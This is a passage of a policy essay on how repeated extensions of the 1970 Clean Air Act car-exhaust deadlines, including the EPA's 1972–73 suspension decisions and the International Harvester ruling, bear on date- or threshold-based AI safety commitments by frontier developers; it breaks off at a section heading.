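# What repeated deadline extensions in technology-forcing regulation teach about binding AI safety commitments

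## What a technology-forcing deadline is, and what Congress required in 1970

Technology-forcing regulation sets a standard that no existing technology can meet and a date by which firms must meet it. The best-known example is the 1970 amendments to the US Clean Air Act. Congress required carmakers to cut the main pollutants in car exhaust by 90% by model years 1975 and 1976, when it was far from clear how anyone would do it. The carmakers called the dates impossible, and regulators and Congress postponed them several times. Cars that came close to the original targets went on sale around 1981. The postponements can be seen as giving in to the industry or as correcting a schedule that was too tight. The right interpretation matters for newer commitments tied to a date or a trigger, including the safety commitments of companies that build advanced AI.

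### Forcing technology and following it

Definitions of technology forcing differ on how far past the state of the art a regulator may reach. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, require only that existing technology cannot meet the standard. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) uses a narrower definition, in which the technology has been shown to work on an experimental or pilot scale but is not ready for wide commercial use. A standard that fits the narrower definition depends on firms making a known device cheap and durable, while one that fits only the wider definition may depend on a discovery.

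The usual alternative to technology forcing is a rule that requires the best technology already on sale. Such a rule is easier to enforce because nobody can claim the equipment is impossible to make. But it gives firms little reason to invent anything, according to Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, because they generally earn nothing by improving on what the regulator already knows about. The National Research Council notes that European governments long required a new emissions technology for cars only after it had succeeded in the American market. This approach works only if some other government forces the technology first.

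Congress used both methods in one statute. According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), the 1970 amendments required the 90% cut from new cars and the best available control technology from major new sources of pollution. For cars, the law fixed only the result. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, stresses that a firm could develop or license any device it liked. That freedom meant the regulator had to judge in advance what an industry could invent. Lee and colleagues think the method's main hazard is that a regulator who guesses wrong may force a technology that costs too much or does not work.

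### California, 1964

Before American regulators turned to technology-forcing, California tried the opposite. *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations* (Miller and Solomon, 2009) calls the state's approach in the early 1960s a technology-following policy. California would require exhaust controls on new cars only once its regulators had certified two devices as effective and affordable. It insisted on two because a single approved device would have given its inventor a monopoly. The rule also gave carmakers a reason to keep quiet about their own progress, since a certified device of theirs would count towards the two. A 1963 state law allowed the state to make controls compulsory on all new cars within a year of certification, according to *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a history of the catalytic converter for the US Department of Transportation.

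In March 1964 the carmakers told California that model year 1967 was the earliest they could manage. In June the state's Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board certified four devices. The applicants named in the board's resolutions, which are in the California Air Resources Board's *Resolutions Index*, were pairs of chemical, metal and parts companies, such as American Cyanamid with Walker Manufacturing. None was a carmaker. Three of the devices were catalytic converters, and the fourth, sold as a "Smog Burner", burnt the exhaust in a flame. All four met the state's limits of 275 parts per million of hydrocarbons and 1.5% carbon monoxide. The applications dated from 1961, so the regulators had known about the devices for about three years when the carmakers gave the 1967 date.

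Certifying two devices would have been enough to trigger the requirement, and California certified four. Controls became mandatory on cars for sale in the state from 1966, as Commercial Motor's *Exhaust-purifiers to be Compulsory in California* reported that summer. In August the carmakers announced that they could, after all, supply their own systems for the 1966 models. Chrysler altered the carburettor and the ignition timing so that the engine ran on a leaner mixture, with less petrol to the same air. General Motors, Ford and American Motors made similar changes and added an air pump. None of these systems was a converter. Dexter found that Chrysler's system was cheaper than the independent developers' devices and that the other carmakers' systems cost the same as those devices. The carmakers used none of the four certified devices, and many of the independent developers stopped working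 on emission controls. Miller and Solomon write that these developers complained that the California process was too unreliable to justify the investment.

It is less clear how much the March statement concealed. Five months is very little time to design, test and plan production of a new system, so the companies probably had most of the work under way when they named 1967. But a forecast one year too long could also have been ordinary caution, and the changes they made were modest. In 1964 the same board recorded that each of the four companies had "actively cooperated" with the state. The US Justice Department took the harsher view and in 1969 sued the industry for conspiring to delay pollution controls. Either way, the carmakers moved their date only after other firms had presented working devices to the regulator.

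### What a catalytic converter does, and why lead ruins it

A catalytic converter is a canister in the exhaust system. Hot exhaust passes over a bed holding small amounts of platinum and similar metals, where unburnt fuel (hydrocarbons) and carbon monoxide react with oxygen to form water vapour and carbon dioxide. The metals speed up the reaction without being consumed, so in principle they can keep working for years.

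The converter has to remove oxygen from nitrogen oxides, the reverse of what it does to the other two pollutants. A "three-way" converter can do both at once, but only while the engine keeps its mixture very close to 14.7 parts of air to one of petrol by weight. That requires an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a computer that keeps correcting the fuel supply. The National Research Council says this equipment came into general use in model year 1981. The nitrogen oxide requirement was therefore much further from existing practice than the requirements for the other two pollutants, for which prototypes had existed since the early 1960s.

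Lead was the other obstacle. Refiners added a lead compound to petrol to raise its octane rating, and the residue from burning it made the catalyst less and less effective. Researchers for the carmakers had encountered the problem by 1957. In a paper that Dexter quotes, they called lead compounds "notorious catalyst poisons" and judged it more practical to develop a lead-resistant catalyst than to remove the lead from the exhaust. The eventual solution was to keep lead out of the fuel. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* recounts that in 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced rules that required unleaded petrol in new cars with converters. Until then, even an excellent converter could fail on the road, because it depended on the fuel that oil companies sold.

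### The 1970 standards

The federal acts of 1965 and 1967 also tied emission limits to what was already feasible, as the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), its ruling on the new standards. In 1967 John Gardner, the cabinet secretary in charge of the acts, told Congress that the state of the art tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". Work on the 1967 act's air quality standards was also slow. By September 1970 Gardner's old department had not approved a single state plan for carrying them out, according to Greco's *The Clean Air Amendments of 1970* (1971).

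Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor of the 1970 bill, argued that Congress should decide what public health required, even if that meant asking industries to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". Senator John Sherman Cooper gave two reasons in the Congressional Record for putting the date into the statute itself. The first was that without a fixed standard, "you won't get the maximum effort on the part of the companies". The second was that the average car lasted ten years, so the full benefit of a clean model would arrive a decade after its introduction, and a later start would delay it further.

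The law that the U.S. Congress enacted on 31 December 1970 gives the cuts as percentages. In June 1971, the EPA converted the cuts for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into grams per mile.

| Pollutant | First model year | Baseline for the 90% cut | Limit (grams per mile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 1975 | legal limit for 1970 cars | 0.41 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1975 | legal limit for 1970 cars | 3.4 |
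| Nitrogen oxides | 1976 | average measured on 1971 cars that no nitrogen oxides standard covered | 0.4 |

The limit on nitrogen oxides for 1975 cars was 3.0 grams per mile, according to the D.C. Circuit. The limit for 1976 models was less than a seventh of that.

A car also had to stay within the limits for its "useful life", which the statute set at five years or 50,000 miles, whichever came first. This was a severe condition for a catalytic converter, which lead in gasoline could disable. Compliance was also slow to test, since the only direct way to prove it was to drive a car 50,000 miles.

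After the act became law, carmakers had less than four years before production of 1975 models would begin in the second half of 1974. They needed about the last two of those years to prepare tools and factories, although their engineers admitted that they could keep improving a design during that time.

A manufacturer that missed the deadline could not legally sell its new cars. Each car needed an EPA certificate that its type met the standards, and each one sold in violation carried a civil penalty of up to $10,000, or up to $10 billion for a million cars.

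### Why a firm may doubt the date

A penalty that large can weaken the deadline it is meant to enforce. By the D.C. Circuit's figures, some 28% of American workers outside farming drew their livelihood from the car industry and its products. If the deadline arrives and no company is ready, the government can halt the sale of new cars or grant more time. Another year of dirty air is a real harm, but smaller and less visible than shut factories, so the government will probably grant the time. A carmaker that foresees this years ahead has less reason to spend money on getting ready, and the more companies reason this way, the more likely it is that none will be ready.

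Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the classic statement of the problem and is part of the work for which Kydland and Prescott received the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics. One of its examples is a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses. Nobody would build there if they could rely on the government never to build dams and levees. But people know that the government will protect the houses once they stand, so they build.

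Their two-period version shows exactly what goes missing. Let x₁ and x₂ stand for what private firms do in the first and second periods, π₁ and π₂ for what the government does, and S for how well society fares overall. Firms look ahead, so x₁ depends on the π₂ that they expect. A government that waits for the second period and then does what is best from that point chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

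A government able to bind itself at the start would add another term to the left-hand side before setting the whole to zero:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

This extra term measures how firms change what they do now because of the policy they expect later, and what that change is worth. For car exhaust, x₁ is the research done before 1975 and π₂ is the strictness of enforcement in 1975. By 1975 the research has either happened or not, and strictness can no longer affect it, so the term drops out and the case for being strict is much weaker. Kydland and Prescott insist that even an official who correctly weighs the whole future at every step may arrive at a worse result than a fixed rule would have given.

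Suppose that preparing for the deadline costs a firm c, that an unready firm loses L if the government enforces the date, and that the firm puts the chance of enforcement at q. Preparing is worthwhile when q × L is greater than c, and a deadline is credible when firms expect that to hold. A larger fine raises L, but a fine so ruinous that no official would impose it also lowers q. A competitor that is ready raises q, because enforcement would no longer stop all car sales.

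Unlike in the flood plain example, nobody in 1970 knew for certain whether the standards were achievable, and a government would gain nothing by holding to an impossible date. Kydland and Prescott think their argument can account for uncertainty, since a rule can state in advance what the government will do in each circumstance it can observe. So a legislature could promise to enforce the date unless the technology really does not exist. But the government can't easily tell whether it exists when the firms asking for more time also run most of the tests.

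### The one-year suspension

Congress wrote a promise of roughly this kind into the act. The historian Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, calls it a "safety valve"; Senator Howard Baker's phrase at the time was a "realistic escape hatch". A manufacturer could ask the EPA's head, the Administrator, to suspend a standard for one year. Applications could begin in January 1972 for the 1975 standards and in January 1973 for the nitrogen oxides standard. The Administrator had to hold a public hearing and decide within 60 days, and could grant the year only on finding all of the following:

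1. The suspension is essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
2. The companies have made "all good faith efforts" to meet the standards.
3. The applicant has established that effective technology is unavailable, or has not been available for long enough to comply in time.
4. The National Academy of Sciences study, and any other information the Administrator has, do not indicate that the technology is available.

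The third condition puts the burden of proof on the company, and the fourth draws on evidence from outside the industry. The act required the EPA to arrange for the Academy, an independent scientific body, to study feasibility, with reports every six months from July 1971. The EPA could make companies run tests and hand over records, and it had to give the Academy any information the study needed. Good faith is the hardest of the four conditions to judge, because a laboratory that tried and failed can look much like one that hardly tried.

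When granting a one-year suspension, the Administrator also had to set interim standards requiring the greatest degree of control that available technology could achieve, with allowance for cost. In effect, Congress made the best-available rule a fallback in case technology-forcing failed.

Congress also provided that a suspension could delay a standard by no more than one year, so the EPA could not keep granting extensions under the clause. Congress itself could still amend the dates whenever enforcing them looked worse than waiting.

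### The AI terms

AI developers, and now some legislatures, are making commitments similar to the car exhaust deadlines. They commit to safeguards by a date or at a trigger before anyone has shown how to build them. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability in a model, such as being able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon, at which stated safeguards become due. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on its thresholds, the safeguards that go with them and its plans for reporting on risk.

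## 1972 to 1973: how carmakers won the first extension

Volvo filed the first application for the one-year suspension on 13 March 1972, which gave the EPA 60 days to decide. International Harvester, which made light trucks and multi-purpose passenger vehicles, applied on 31 March. Ford, Chrysler and General Motors followed on 5 April. All five wanted another year to meet the 1975 limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. Henry Ford II had already warned that the timetable would require "suspension of most U.S. automotive operations", according to Time's *Environment* that spring. William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's Administrator, held public hearings from 10 to 27 April and refused all the applications on 12 May, the last day allowed. He granted the suspension eleven months later, after the American carmakers had won an appeal and some of their test cars had come much closer to the limits.

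### One car in 500

When the hearings opened, nobody knew how much progress the industry had made. The government had settled its 1969 conspiracy suit through a consent decree that forbade carmakers to share research on emission controls. Vinsel argues that the decree left an information vacuum, which the EPA filled through its own assessments and hearings. The agency subpoenaed eight carmakers that had not applied for an extension, along with the makers of catalysts and other devices. In all, it obtained results for 500 test vehicles, 384 from carmakers and 116 from suppliers.

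Only one of the 500 cars, Chrysler's car number 333, met both limits, and only when the EPA excluded some high readings that it blamed on engine faults. No car had covered the 50,000 miles of the statutory useful life, and only a few had reached 20,000. The results were also hard to interpret because companies used different test procedures, did not always specify the fuel, and seldom repeated a test that gave an odd result. A high reading could mean that the technology did not work, or that the engineers were testing something other than their best system.

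Ruckelshaus therefore relied on a forecast. His staff took the type of system that looked most effective, a converter with a platinum-type catalyst plus changes to the engine, and estimated what it would emit at the end of its useful life:

50,000-mile emissions = 4,000-mile emissions × deterioration factor

The calculation starts at 4,000 miles because a new engine has settled down by then. The deterioration factor is the ratio between the two readings. A factor of 2 means emissions double as the car ages, and a factor below 1 means the car gets cleaner. The staff also raised the companies' figures to allow for traces of lead in petrol and for the difference between a prototype and a production car. They lowered the figures where engineers had tuned a car to emit less nitrogen oxide than the 1975 rules required, and again on the assumption that the owner would replace the converter once.

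Almost everything depended on the deterioration factor, the multiplier used to forecast a car's emissions at the end of its useful life from its reading at 4,000 miles. For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, the EPA used an average factor of 0.80, while the National Academy of Sciences, which was conducting the feasibility study that Congress had ordered, used 2.5. To meet the limit of 0.41 grams per mile, a car could therefore emit up to 0.51 at 4,000 miles by the EPA's factor but only 0.16 by the Academy's. A hypothetical car that emitted 0.30 at 4,000 miles would end its useful life at 0.24 by the EPA's forecast, well within the limit, and at 0.75 by the Academy's, almost twice the limit.

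The result for Chrysler's car 333, the one car that had met the limits, also depended on whose factor was used. Its 4,000-mile reading was 0.27 after the adjustment for lead. The EPA's factor of 0.67 gives about 0.18 at 50,000 miles. The Academy's factor would give about 0.68, and the car would have failed.

The replacement converter explains only a little of this difference. By the Academy's estimates, one replacement would lower the achievable hydrocarbon level by about a quarter, from 1.1 to 0.8 grams per mile, but the two factors differ threefold. The D.C. Circuit complained that Ruckelshaus never explained why Ford's emissions would not rise with age. In other data that his own staff had used, Ford's converters removed only 21% to 53% of hydrocarbons at 50,000 miles.

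The forecast for General Motors used those data and was even weaker. General Motors had concentrated on a different kind of catalyst and had no test cars with the system the EPA preferred. So the staff started with the exhaust emissions of a General Motors car without a converter and calculated what would remain if it had one that worked as well as those on test cars made mainly by Ford.

### Who had to prove what

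Ford, Chrysler, General Motors and International Harvester appealed. The D.C. Circuit heard the case on 18 December 1972 and the next day ordered Ruckelshaus to explain how his refusal fitted with the Academy's January 1972 report, in which the Academy had found that the necessary technology was "not available at this time". He answered that the two were consistent. The Academy had also said in the report that the larger manufacturers might qualify if they could replace converters, use low-lead fuel and average emissions across their production cars.

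On 10 February 1973 the court sent the applications back to the EPA administrator. It first rejected General Motors' argument that only technology in existence at the time of the application could count as "available", because carmakers could go on improving a design while they prepared their factories. Ford's own vice president for engineering had given 1 November 1973 as the last date for adding proven new technology to the 1975 cars. The EPA was therefore entitled to forecast what technology would be available.

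The court then put the burden of proof on the companies, since they held the data, but they had to show only that they more likely than not could not comply. The judges thought that the test results met that standard because they were the only actual measurements available. To override those measurements with a forecast, the EPA had to show that its method was reliable. It had based its forecasts on one Ford car, one Chrysler car and one hypothetical General Motors car, and it had given no margin of error, although the Academy had put the error in the manufacturers' data alone at 20% to 30%.

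This is a persuasive criticism of the forecast. As a general rule of proof, however, it can help a firm that tests few promising systems, because that firm also produces little evidence that the standard is achievable. General Motors had hardly tested the best available catalyst, and the court then faulted the EPA for having to guess how such a catalyst would perform on a General Motors car. The statute guarded against this by requiring good faith, but Ruckelshaus had not ruled on good faith in 1972.

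Chief Judge Bazelon agreed that the case should go back to the EPA but doubted that judges could assess "dynamometer extrapolations". He would have required the agency to let the companies challenge its method before it decided, even if that took 30 days longer than the statute allowed. The EPA had published the technical appendix with its calculations on 27 July 1972, more than two months after it refused the extension, so nobody could question them at the hearings.

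The U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) contains the forecast that the EPA made the following spring, with much more data. This time the staff sent the companies a proposed method on 9 March, met their engineers and changed several disputed features. They replaced the single best car with the best system for each family of engines, and simulated the official tests about 250,000 times to find results that they could predict with 95% confidence. These are the shares of sales that they were confident could meet the 1975 limits in the government's certification tests:

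| Company | Share of sales |
|---|---|
| General Motors | at least 93% |
| Ford | 55% |
| American Motors | 26% |
| International Harvester | 26% |
| Chrysler | none |
| Whole industry | at least 66% |

In 1972 the EPA forecast that all three big companies could comply. A year later, that looked nearly right for General Motors, although the EPA had based its forecast for the company on a hypothetical car. Chrysler was the only company with a real car that met the limits, yet the staff could not be confident that any of its models would comply. The figures are cautious minimums, so some Chrysler models might have complied. Even so, they support the court's view that one successful prototype is poor evidence of what a company can certify across its range.

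### Which mistake would cost more

The judges made the amount of proof required depend on the harm that each possible mistake would do, rather than asking only which side had the better evidence on feasibility. They concluded that wrongly refusing the one-year extension was riskier than wrongly granting it.

The court gave no figures, but its logic fits a short formula. Let p be the chance that the industry can meet the standards on time. Let G be the cost of granting a year that the industry does not need, and R the cost of refusing a year that it does need. On average, granting costs pG and refusing costs (1 − p)R, so refusal is the better choice only when

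p > R / (R + G).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the EPA should refuse whenever success is more likely than not. If a wrongful refusal is four times as harmful, the agency should refuse only when it is more than 80% sure of success. The ratio of four is only an example, but two people who agree about the technology can disagree about the extension because they weigh the mistakes differently.

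The court thought that another year at the 1974 limits would do little harm. The National Academy of Sciences had estimated that it would have little effect on total emissions, because 1974 cars already emitted 80% less hydrocarbon and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. The judges added that a strict standard might even make the air dirtier, because people might keep their old cars if the 1975 models cost more and drove badly. The Academy expected the new equipment to add about $214 to the price of a car, and it warned of stalling and hesitation after a cold start.

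The argument about old cars soon became much weaker. By April 1973 Ruckelshaus had found that cars with converters would drive about as well as 1973 models, which were selling at a record rate, and would use little or no extra fuel. The Academy's newer estimate of the added cost was about $160. He thought customers were highly unlikely to reject the cars, but accepted that production problems could have a similar effect by keeping new cars off the market.

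The estimate that a delay would do little harm to the air held up better, with some exceptions. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, had warned in *The California Emission Experiment* that a delay would force large cities into measures such as petrol rationing to meet federal air quality standards. Ruckelshaus told the Senate that he did not expect the extra pollution by itself to require rationing anywhere. His staff predicted no measurable difference in smog-forming oxidants in 21 of the 26 regions that needed traffic controls to reduce them, but predicted the same for carbon monoxide in only 7 of 25 regions. These predictions assumed interim standards stricter than the 1974 limits and full compliance in 1976.

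George Allen, an EPA enforcement official on the hearing panel, had taken the opposite view of R in 1972. He said the agency could correct a mistaken refusal but "probably can't correct" a mistaken extension. If the agency refused the extra year and nobody could meet the standard in 1975, the companies could apply again and the agency could relax the rule. But if it granted the year and the technology turned out to work, companies would already have relied on the later date, and the agency could hardly take the extension back.

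If Allen is right, a wrongful refusal does little harm, which favours refusing even when success is doubtful. Later events partly support his argument. After the refusal, Chrysler's managers felt considerable pressure to choose a catalyst system quickly. Carmakers ordered tools and committed themselves to building plants before they had finished designing the parts. In April 1973 it was still possible for them to fit converters to all their 1975 cars. Six cars from General Motors' newest test fleet had completed 50,000 miles, of which three met the limits at the end and two more came close. The statutory date would have prompted some of this work anyway, but granting the extension in May 1972 would have removed much of the reason to hurry.

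Allen's argument has a time-inconsistency problem, because firms that hear it can expect the agency to reverse its refusal. The D.C. Circuit raised a different objection, about the companies that were ready.

### The leader's penalty

The judges thought Ford was ahead of General Motors and called it ironic that this lead might hurt Ford. They reasoned that if one of the three large companies could not comply in the spring or summer of 1974, just before production of the 1975 models began, the government would probably lower the standard to whatever that company could achieve. By then the leader would have equipped its factories to meet the full standard. Its cars would be cleaner than the law required but would probably cost more and perform worse than the laggard's, and the court could see no remedy for this.

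This is a strong argument against late extensions, and it concerns incentives as well as fairness. A company that expects the regulator to wait for the slowest firm has a reason not to be the fastest, so the companies best able to show that a standard is feasible have the least to gain from doing so.

The details were less well supported than the principle. According to the EPA's April 1973 figures, General Motors led and Ford was well behind. The EPA also found little evidence that the cleaner cars would drive worse, though they would still cost more to make. General Motors was itself asking for the extra year, so it evidently did not regard every extension as a penalty. An early extension does less damage than a late one because a leader has spent less by then, but it still reduces the reward for having prepared.

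In a footnote, the court considered requiring a lagging carmaker to meet the full standard on a percentage of its cars, so that it could not profit from the delay. The court decided that Congress had not intended this and that it would create innumerable administrative problems, though Ruckelshaus soon found a workable version.

The White House worried about what would happen if only one manufacturer met the standard. In *Guidance to Bill Ruckelshaus on Implications of the Clean Air Act*, a memorandum written two weeks after the ruling, Cole (1973) pointed out that the law would then halt production of every other make, and asked how the government could "keep all companies in equitable competition". A manufacturer that meets the standard makes enforcement more believable only if it can supply most of the market. The EPA forecast that complying cars from the whole industry would cover 66%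 of sales, which Ruckelshaus did not think was enough to meet the basic demand for new cars.

The court accepted that test of basic demand. It agreed with the EPA that the law did not guarantee buyers every model and engine, and remarked that the preferences of "hot rodders" should not outweigh clean air. But it wanted the agency to show that the industry could produce enough complying cars.

### A shutdown that nobody expected

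In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit wrote that the EPA's power to halt car sales, the main penalty for missing the deadline, "would undoubtedly never be exercised" because so many jobs depended on those sales. Senator Muskie had said in the 1970 debate that he expected Congress to step in if a shutdown were near.

This complicates the court's case for a high R. If no shutdown would happen, its cost should count for little. That leaves the harm from a last-minute relaxation and the possibility that companies would comply by building far fewer cars. Those harms are real, but smaller than the collapse the carmakers were predicting.

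The same penalty also weakened the requirement of good faith. In the second round of hearings, witnesses questioned Chrysler's commitment, partly because of a dispute over its choice of catalyst supplier. Ruckelshaus found that Chrysler had sacrificed some technical progress to save money, but he still concluded, "with serious reservations", that it had met the requirement. His decisive reason was that a finding of bad faith could force the company to close in 1975, which would hurt its workers and suppliers. A smaller penalty, such as a fee for each car, would have let him act on his doubts without threatening the company's survival, but the statute did not provide for one.

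### Does a safety valve make a rule firmer?

The court argued that a strict rule is easier to defend when it includes a limited exception for cases in which compliance is impossible. The one-year suspension was such a "safety valve". The judges thought that using it for 1975 would strengthen the absolute requirement for 1976, and they said that their decision gave no support for any further suspension.

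This is sensible, because a government that refuses every request may end up enforcing a standard that nobody can meet, and then have to back down quickly. If it has already given the companies the extra year the law allowed, it can be stricter when that year ends.

However, the argument depends on the extensions ending, and nothing in the court's comparison of harms would end them. In 1976, another year's delay would again do little harm to the air, and shutting factories would still be disastrous. The same reasoning could justify another year, and then another. The only outside limit was the statutory ban on a second suspension, which Congress was free to change.

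Two days after Ruckelshaus granted the one-year extension, a Wall Street Journal editorial reported that carmakers were starting a campaign to persuade Congress to roll back the standards. The editorial supported the extension but said the companies should concentrate on meeting the existing limits. Muskie had it printed in the record of his hearings. At those hearings, Senator Randolph, the chairman of the full committee, insisted that there could be "no further postponement".

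### The decision of 11 April 1973

The court could not order a suspension because Ruckelshaus had never ruled on good faith or the public interest. It gave him 60 days to decide all the statutory questions, told him to allow some cross-examination, and suggested that he consider interim standards. It also removed light trucks from the 1975 requirements, reasoning that Congress had meant them for passenger cars. New hearings began on 12 March and lasted more than two weeks.

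By then the carmakers' case had changed. In 1972 the argument had been almost entirely about whether a prototype could pass the tests. In 1973 Ruckelshaus concluded that the available technology could probably pass, although he saw a significant risk that too few models would do so. In February 1973 the Academy reported that cars with converters would pass certification and that the industry could build enough of them, but it doubted that they would stay within the limits in ordinary use. The EPA had therefore refused the extension in 1972, when the Academy said the technology was unavailable, and granted it in 1973, after the Academy had become much more optimistic.

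Ruckelshaus reconciled the two by pointing to the Academy's remaining doubts and to a passage in which most of its committee called a one-year suspension "prudent". But his decisive reason was the danger of starting mass production everywhere at once. The industry would need more than ten million catalysts in the first year, and neither carmakers nor suppliers had made them on that scale. General Motors said it had cut short its usual testing of new machinery and that serious unforeseen problems were very probable. Ford claimed catalyst production could go wrong in two to three times as many ways as production of other new parts.

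Ruckelshaus said he might have discounted these warnings if they had come only from companies that wanted a delay. But Walker Manufacturing, which made catalyst containers, gave the same warning in the strongest terms, and the catalyst maker W. R. Grace agreed more mildly. Both stood to lose sales if the EPA postponed the nationwide use of converters, so their testimony was better evidence than the carmakers' forecasts. The other four suppliers were more confident about their own factories, but none denied that the process as a whole might run into trouble. Still, Ruckelshaus admitted that nobody could put a number on the risk.

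He saw three options: in effect require converters on every conventional 1975 car, set interim standards that needed no converters, or require converters on part of each company's output. He chose to phase converters in, starting with California, which bought about 10% of the country's new cars. The limits below are in grams per mile under the 1975 test procedure.

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
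|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled cars | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limits for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim limits for 1975, outside California | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limits for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original limits for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Federal law allowed California to set stricter limits than the rest of the country if the EPA approved them. The state had asked for 0.9 on hydrocarbons and 17 on carbon monoxide. Ruckelshaus approved the hydrocarbon limit but replaced the carbon monoxide limit with a federal one of 9.0, so that cars sold in California would need converters. He expected most models sold elsewhere to pass with engine changes alone.

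A single national standard could also have put converters on a fraction of new cars, but the fraction would have varied between companies. The most advanced companies might have passed without converters, while those furthest behind would have had to fit them to almost every car. The least capable firms would have gained most of the experience. The California requirement made every company use converters on a share of each model line, but not on its whole output. This was close to the partial requirement for laggards that the court had dismissed as impractical, except that it applied to cars sold in one state rather than to a set percentage of cars. It also used the state's existing enforcement system and exposed Detroit to competition from Honda and Mazda, which sold an unusually large share of their American cars in California.

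Honda's new engine easily passed the 1975 limits without a converter. Ruckelshaus thought strict standards would help such an engine prove itself in the market, but that other manufacturers would need well over five years to retool their factories to build it. He expected the California plan to teach companies more about production than about wear on the road, because the 1975 models would go on sale in late summer 1974, only a few months before testing of the 1976 models began.

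White (1973) wrote in *The auto pollution muddle* that all the parties promptly condemned the compromise. Time quoted Nader calling it "capitulation to the domestic auto industry, pure and simple". The chairman of General Motors was "dismayed", and Henry Ford II promised to look for ways to soften both the interim and the final standards. He doubted that his company could meet even the interim limits across its full range without converters on most of its cars. Ruckelshaus told the Senate that the court would have reversed him if he had ignored the risks of introducing converters everywhere at once.

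He expected only about 10% of the 1975 cars sold outside California to need converters. Together with California's cars, that would have been roughly a fifth of the market. Carmakers used far more converters than that. According to Dexter, General Motors fitted them to all its 1975 cars, Chrysler to 75%, Ford to 70% and American Motors to a third. Muskie (1975), in *Clean Air Act*, reprinted an article from the journal Science that put the General Motors figure at 85%. The article also claimed that in 1973 the company had called converters on its 1975 models out of the question. That claim is too strong, since General Motors had proposed using them in California.

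Even at 85%, the company that had warned most insistently about production trouble had put catalytic converters on most of its cars in the first year. One reason was that converters let engineers tune engines for fuel economy and clean up the exhaust afterwards. The risk of a chaotic start looks smaller in hindsight than it did to Ruckelshaus. But it was never fully tested, because the interim standards let a company sell many of its models without converters if the supply failed.

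## 1973 to 1977: the deadlines move again

After the April 1973 suspension, carmakers had until model year 1976 to meet the original limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. The EPA and Congress then postponed parts of the car standards four more times. In July 1973 the EPA delayed the nitrogen oxides limit by a year. In 1974 Congress delayed all three limits after an oil embargo. In 1975 EPA Administrator Russell Train added another year because converters might emit dangerous amounts of sulfuric acid. In 1977 Congress rewrote the schedule and relaxed the final limit on nitrogen oxides.

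The table shows the schedule after each decision, for cars sold outside California. Each cell gives the limits for hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, in that order, in grams per mile. The last column shows the limits that finally applied.

| Model year | 1970 act | After the EPA's 1973 suspensions | After the 1974 act | After Train's 1975 suspension | After the 1977 act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
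| 1975 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 3.1 | 1.5 / 15 / 3.1 | 1.5 / 15 / 3.1 | 1.5 / 15 / 3.1 | 1.5 / 15 / 3.1 |
| 1976 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 0.4 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 2.0 | 1.5 / 15 / 3.1 | 1.5 / 15 / 3.1 | 1.5 / 15 / 3.1 |
| 1977 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 0.4 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 0.4 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 2.0 | 1.5 / 15 / 2.0 | 1.5 / 15 / 2.0 |
| 1978 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 0.4 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 0.4 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 0.4 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 0.4 | 1.5 / 15 / 2.0 |
| 1979 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 0.4 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 0.4 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 0.4 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 0.4 | 1.5 / 15 / 2.0 |
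| 1980 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 0.4 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 0.4 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 0.4 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 0.4 | 0.41 / 7.0 / 2.0 |
| 1981 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 0.4 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 0.4 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 0.4 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 0.4 | 0.41 / 3.4 / 1.0 |

Dexter gives 2.0 for nitrogen oxides in 1976 and looser carbon monoxide limits for 1980 and 1981, but the figures above are those in the statutes. Changes in the tests also complicate comparisons. The D.C. Circuit's figure of 3.0 for nitrogen oxides in 1975 and the 3.1 in the table are the same limit, restated for a new test procedure. In 1977 Congress ordered that cars after model year 1978 take a stricter test, which measured petrol vapour escaping from the whole vehicle.

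### Nitrogen oxides, July 1973

The July 1973 decision is the easiest of the four to defend. The EPA used the one suspension the 1970 act allowed for nitrogen oxides, moving the limit of 0.4 grams per mile from 1976 to 1977, and set an interim standard of 2.0. Engines form nitrogen oxides when they burn fuel at high temperatures, so carmakers reduced them by feeding some exhaust back into the cylinders and delaying the spark. Both methods made the engine less efficient. Universal Oil Products, a catalyst maker, had proposed a three-way converter by 1973, but the first car to use one went on sale more than three years later.

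### The common front breaks

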